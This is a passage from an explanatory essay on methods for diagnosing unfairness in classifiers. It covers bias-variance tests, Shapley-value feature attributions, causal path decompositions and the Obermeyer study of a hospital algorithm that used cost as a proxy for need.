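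One version of the program shuffles people between groups 5,000 times to see whether chance could explain the difference in error. It labels the problem as bias if the difference in bias is at least 1.5 times the difference in variance, as variance if the difference in variance is at least 1.5 times the difference in bias, and as both otherwise. As the paper states it, this rule depends on the units. Suppose two groups' essay marks differ by 0.3 in bias and 0.15 in variance, so the label is bias. If the teacher multiplies all marks by ten, the differences become 3 and 15, because variance is in squared units, and the label changes to variance.

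The other version, a fluctuation test, puts people in order, for instance by age, and keeps a running total of how far each error R is from the average error:

W = (1 / (σ√n)) × Σ (R − average R)

Here n is the number of people and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If the model treats all ages alike, W stays near zero. If its predictions are too high for the young, W climbs and then falls back. The test reports bias if W ever goes above 1.358 or below -1.358, the usual 5 percent limit. It uses a stricter limit when it also tests for variance. Suppose there are 400 people, σ is 0.5, and errors are 0.1 above average in the younger half and 0.1 below in the older half. W then peaks at about 2. With 100 people it peaks at about 1, and the test would usually miss the same bias. To test for variance, the program removes any shift it has found in the average, then repeats the calculation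 with squared errors.

Debelak simulated 500 cases at a time with known problems. The table shows how often each version gave the right label:

| True difference between groups | Shuffling and the 1.5 rule | Fluctuation test |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 47% | 89% |
| Variance | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 27% | 80% |
| Neither | 94% | 96% |

The fluctuation test did better overall in these simulations but worse on real records. Debelak altered a model's predictions for about 9,000 people in the Adult data, adding a constant error for everyone under 25 and random noise for everyone who worked more than 55 hours a week. The 1.5 rule identified the constant error as bias and the noise as variance. The fluctuation test classified each problem as both bias and variance, probably because even trivial differences are statistically significant in a sample that large.

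Another simulation shows that a measure can find an affected group without finding the cause. Boys mostly wrote on one topic and girls on another, and the model marked one topic too low regardless of who wrote the essay. The fluctuation test always detected a problem, but it identified the topic in only 66 percent of the simulations.

### Sharing a gap among features

A developer may also want to know which of the classifier's inputs, or features, widen a gap. The usual tool is the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players of a game. Each player's share is the average amount they add to the payoff across every order in which the players could join.

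Suppose a classifier that uses only income has a gap of 10 points, one that uses only postcode has a gap of 6, and one that uses both has a gap of 12. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 8. Postcode adds 6 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its share is 4. The shares add up to the gap, but they don't predict how the gap would change if the developer removed a feature. Dropping income would narrow the gap by 6 points, from 12 to 6, although its share is 8.

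Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, apply the rule twice. At the first stage the players are the groups, and the payoff is a rate, such as the true positive rate, divided by what a random classifier would achieve. If v(A) and v(B) are the payoffs for each group alone, and v(AB) the payoff for everyone together, the shares are

share of A = ½ [ v(AB) + v(A) − v(B) ]

share of B = ½ [ v(AB) + v(B) − v(A) ]

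The difference between the shares is v(A) − v(B), which is the ordinary gap in different units. At the second stage the players are the features, and each feature gets a part of each group's share. The difference between a feature's two parts is its contribution to the gap, which widens the gap if positive and narrows it if negative.

The researchers tried this on the Adult data with four features. The gap was 0.482, or 24 percentage points of true positive rate, and their figures imply rates of about 84 percent for men and 60 percent for women. They also tried other ways of dividing it, including the equal surplus rule, which gives each feature what it achieves alone and splits the remainder equally. In percentage points, the contributions were:

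| | Shapley value | Equal surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 41 |
| Weekly hours | 14 | 11 |
| Years of education | 3 | −8 |
| Marital status | −15 | −20 |
| Total | 24 | 24 |

Under both rules, age and hours widen the gap and marital status offsets part of it, although an earlier study had named marital status as a main source of unfairness. Education's contribution could be due to chance in both columns. The sizes of the contributions are much less certain than their signs, since age accounts for almost twice as much under one rule as under the other. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use a majority vote among five rules to decide whether a feature matters, but this doesn't determine the size of its contribution.

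Measuring a feature's effect on each group separately can help a developer avoid levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making people worse off. If income raises acceptance for both men and women, but more for men, reducing its influence narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. Reducing the influence of a feature that raises men's acceptance and lowers women's does help women.

Features can also offset each other exactly, so a classifier with no gap may still use them very unequally. When the researchers adjusted the finished predictions to equalise error rates, all four contributions shrank to about one point or less, even though nobody's age or working hours had changed. The contributions therefore describe how the classifier turns its inputs into decisions, but they don't explain why men's and women's records differ.

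### Direct, indirect and spurious paths

That second question is about society, and *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates it with a dispute over admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. Gender might have affected the decisions directly, or it might have affected which departments people applied to, some of which had lower admission rates. Many people would object to the direct effect but accept the effect through choice of department.

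Two imaginary universities each admit 53 percent of men and 39 percent of women overall. In the first, every department admits men and women at those rates. In the second, science admits 60 percent of both men and women and arts admits 32 percent of both, but three quarters of men apply to science and three quarters of women apply to arts. Data on a million more applicants would make the two overall rates more precise without showing which university produced them.

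Plečko and Bareinboim argue that statistical measures in general can't distinguish the mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, makes the same argument about educational tests. Testers flag a question when people of equal ability but from different groups do unequally well on it, which shows a disparity but not its cause.

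Recording the department would distinguish the two universities, but the same problem arises if native and non-native speakers choose different departments. Language may influence the choice, or the place where people grew up may have influenced both their language and their choice. Researchers call the first an indirect effect, because group membership acts through something else, here the department, and the second a spurious effect, because a common cause produces it.

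The loan classifier's acceptance rates of 45 and 24 percent can illustrate all three kinds of effect. The two middle rows are invented:

| Applicants | Group the lender treats them as | Their finances are what they would be in | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | B | 24% |
| B | A | B | 29% |
| B | A | A | 40% |
| A | A | A | 45% |

The direct effect is 5 points, the indirect effect 11 and the spurious effect 5, which together make the gap of 21. In symbols,

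- direct effect = P(y_{A,W_B} | B) − P(y_B | B)
- indirect effect = P(y_A | B) − P(y_{A,W_B} | B)
- spurious effect = P(y_A | A) − P(y_A | B)

where y_A means acceptance if the person belonged to A, W_B means finances as they would be in B, and the letter after the bar is the person's actual group. These are the definitions in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), with the signs arranged so that the effects add up to the gap.

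The effects can offset each other. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a small example in which the direct effect lowers women's chances by a sixth and the spurious effect raises them by a sixth. An auditor who compared only the two groups' rates could conclude that nothing was wrong. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a classifier to accept both groups at equal rates almost never ensures that the separate effects are acceptable.

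Nobody can observe the middle rows of the table, so the analyst has to make assumptions to estimate them. The analyst needs a diagram of what influences what, data on the important common causes, and comparable people in both groups. Plečko and Bareinboim reduce the work with a standard diagram that sorts everything into group membership, common causes, factors in between and the outcome. But somebody still has to decide where each factor goes, and Monjezi and colleagues showed that the data may fit several diagrams. People must also judge which paths are fair. Suk accepts that causal analysis helps only if the diagram is right and there are good reasons for treating a path as permissible.

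Some statisticians doubt that group membership can be a cause, because nobody can change a person's race or sex and see what happens. Others follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who accepts imaginary changes if they are clearly defined in the model, and points out that the moon causes tides although nobody can move it. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, avoid the dispute by studying parts of group membership that people can change. In the 1980s, a question about basketball on the SAT, an American college admissions test, had the largest difference in results between the sexes. The relevant part here is exposure to sport, so it is useful to ask how girls would have done with the exposure typical of boys. A question in a 2019 New York algebra exam required students to know how many wheels bicycles and tricycles have, which put some English learners at a disadvantage.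 The relevant part in that case is vocabulary, and the exam board could fix the question by stating the number of wheels.

### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The health care algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs is a hard case for all these methods. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it at a large American hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital used the algorithm's scores to choose patients for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It automatically identified patients in the top 3 percent for enrolment and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

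The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the threshold for automatic enrolment | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An evaluator who checked the scores against the label the algorithm was built to predict would have found the algorithm nearly fair. Comparing acceptance rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those above the automatic threshold, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. The fault appears only in the last row, which shows that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

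Black patients cost the health system an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an algorithm that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible explanations for the lower spending, including poorer access to care, less trust in doctors and discrimination, but they couldn't separate these with their data.

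The researchers used a simulation to estimate the size of the problem. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes this increase as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the researchers tested new labels in a separate experiment, with smaller effects. They trained otherwise identical models on different labels and compared the patients with the top 3 percent of scores. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of this group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions.

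Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent. If it had chosen those predicted to have the most chronic conditions, the figure would have been 26.9 percent.

The diagnostic methods above would have been of little help here. There was hardly any gap in predicted costs to split into noise, bias and variance, and more data would have made the cost predictions more accurate without making them fairer. Shapley values could have divided the accuracy of those predictions among features, but the predictions were of the wrong outcome. A causal analysis could have found the fault if the analyst had included both illness and cost in the diagram, but an analyst who thought to do that would already have suspected the label.

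Obermeyer and colleagues found the cause of the algorithm's unfairness because they had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with its scores. They also knew the algorithm's inputs and what it had been trained to predict, which companies usually keep secret. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and argue that auditors should ask who chose the target, what alternatives they considered and why the target represents the real goal.

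### Should the measure include the diagnosis?

The case for including it is that everyone who calculates the score then gets the explanation too. The entropy index already works this way, with its between-group and within-group parts. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, propose another such measure for linear models, which add up weighted features to produce a score. It is zero when scores have the same distribution in every group, and otherwise it is the sum of four parts:

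unfairness = direct + indirect + interaction + structural

The direct part comes from the weight the model puts on group membership, and the indirect part comes from differences in the groups' average features. The structural part comes from differences in how widely the groups' scores vary. The interaction measures how much the direct and indirect parts reinforce or offset each other.

Suppose two groups, A and B, are the same size and their scores vary equally. A model subtracts 10 points for belonging to B, and B's other features lower the group's average score by another 20. The direct part of the measure is then 25, the indirect part is 100 and the interaction is 100, for a total of 225. If the model instead added 20 points for belonging to B, the parts would be 100, 100 and −200. The total would be zero, so only the parts would show that the model used group membership.

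However, "direct" has a narrow meaning here. If the developer deletes the group column, the direct part becomes zero, even if the model can infer group membership from the remaining columns. The split accounts exactly for the model's arithmetic but doesn't explain why the groups' features differ.

The case for analyzing causes separately from the score is strongest when the cause lies outside the program. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Youngmann and colleagues, 2025) describes ExDis, a system that searches a dataset for subgroups with large disparities and for factors that affect the two sides differently. The user has to supply the causal diagram, and the results depend on the dataset including all the important common causes. If such an analysis were part of the score, two auditors with the same data and different diagrams would report different amounts of unfairness,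 and a developer could choose the diagram that made its classifier look fairest.

A separate analysis also makes it possible to question the explanation. In one of Blau and colleagues' examples, 65 percent of immigrant manual workers have health insurance, compared with 84 percent of immigrants in general. The factor they highlight, earning $25,000 to $55,000, raises manual workers' chance of coverage by 2 percent and lowers the chance for immigrants in general by 1 percent. This narrows the gap, so the factor can't have created it.

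A developer can investigate many causes inside the program without a causal diagram, by changing one thing and calculating the measure again. Chen, Johansson and Sontag changed the amount of training data, and Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label. If nothing else changes, the difference in the results is the effect of that change, apart from chance.

The measure should therefore include splits that follow from its arithmetic, and it should be easy to recalculate after each change. Explanations that depend on assumptions about society belong in a separate analysis that states those assumptions. The choice of label also belongs in a separate analysis, because checking the label requires information from outside the score, such as the laboratory results in the hospital study.
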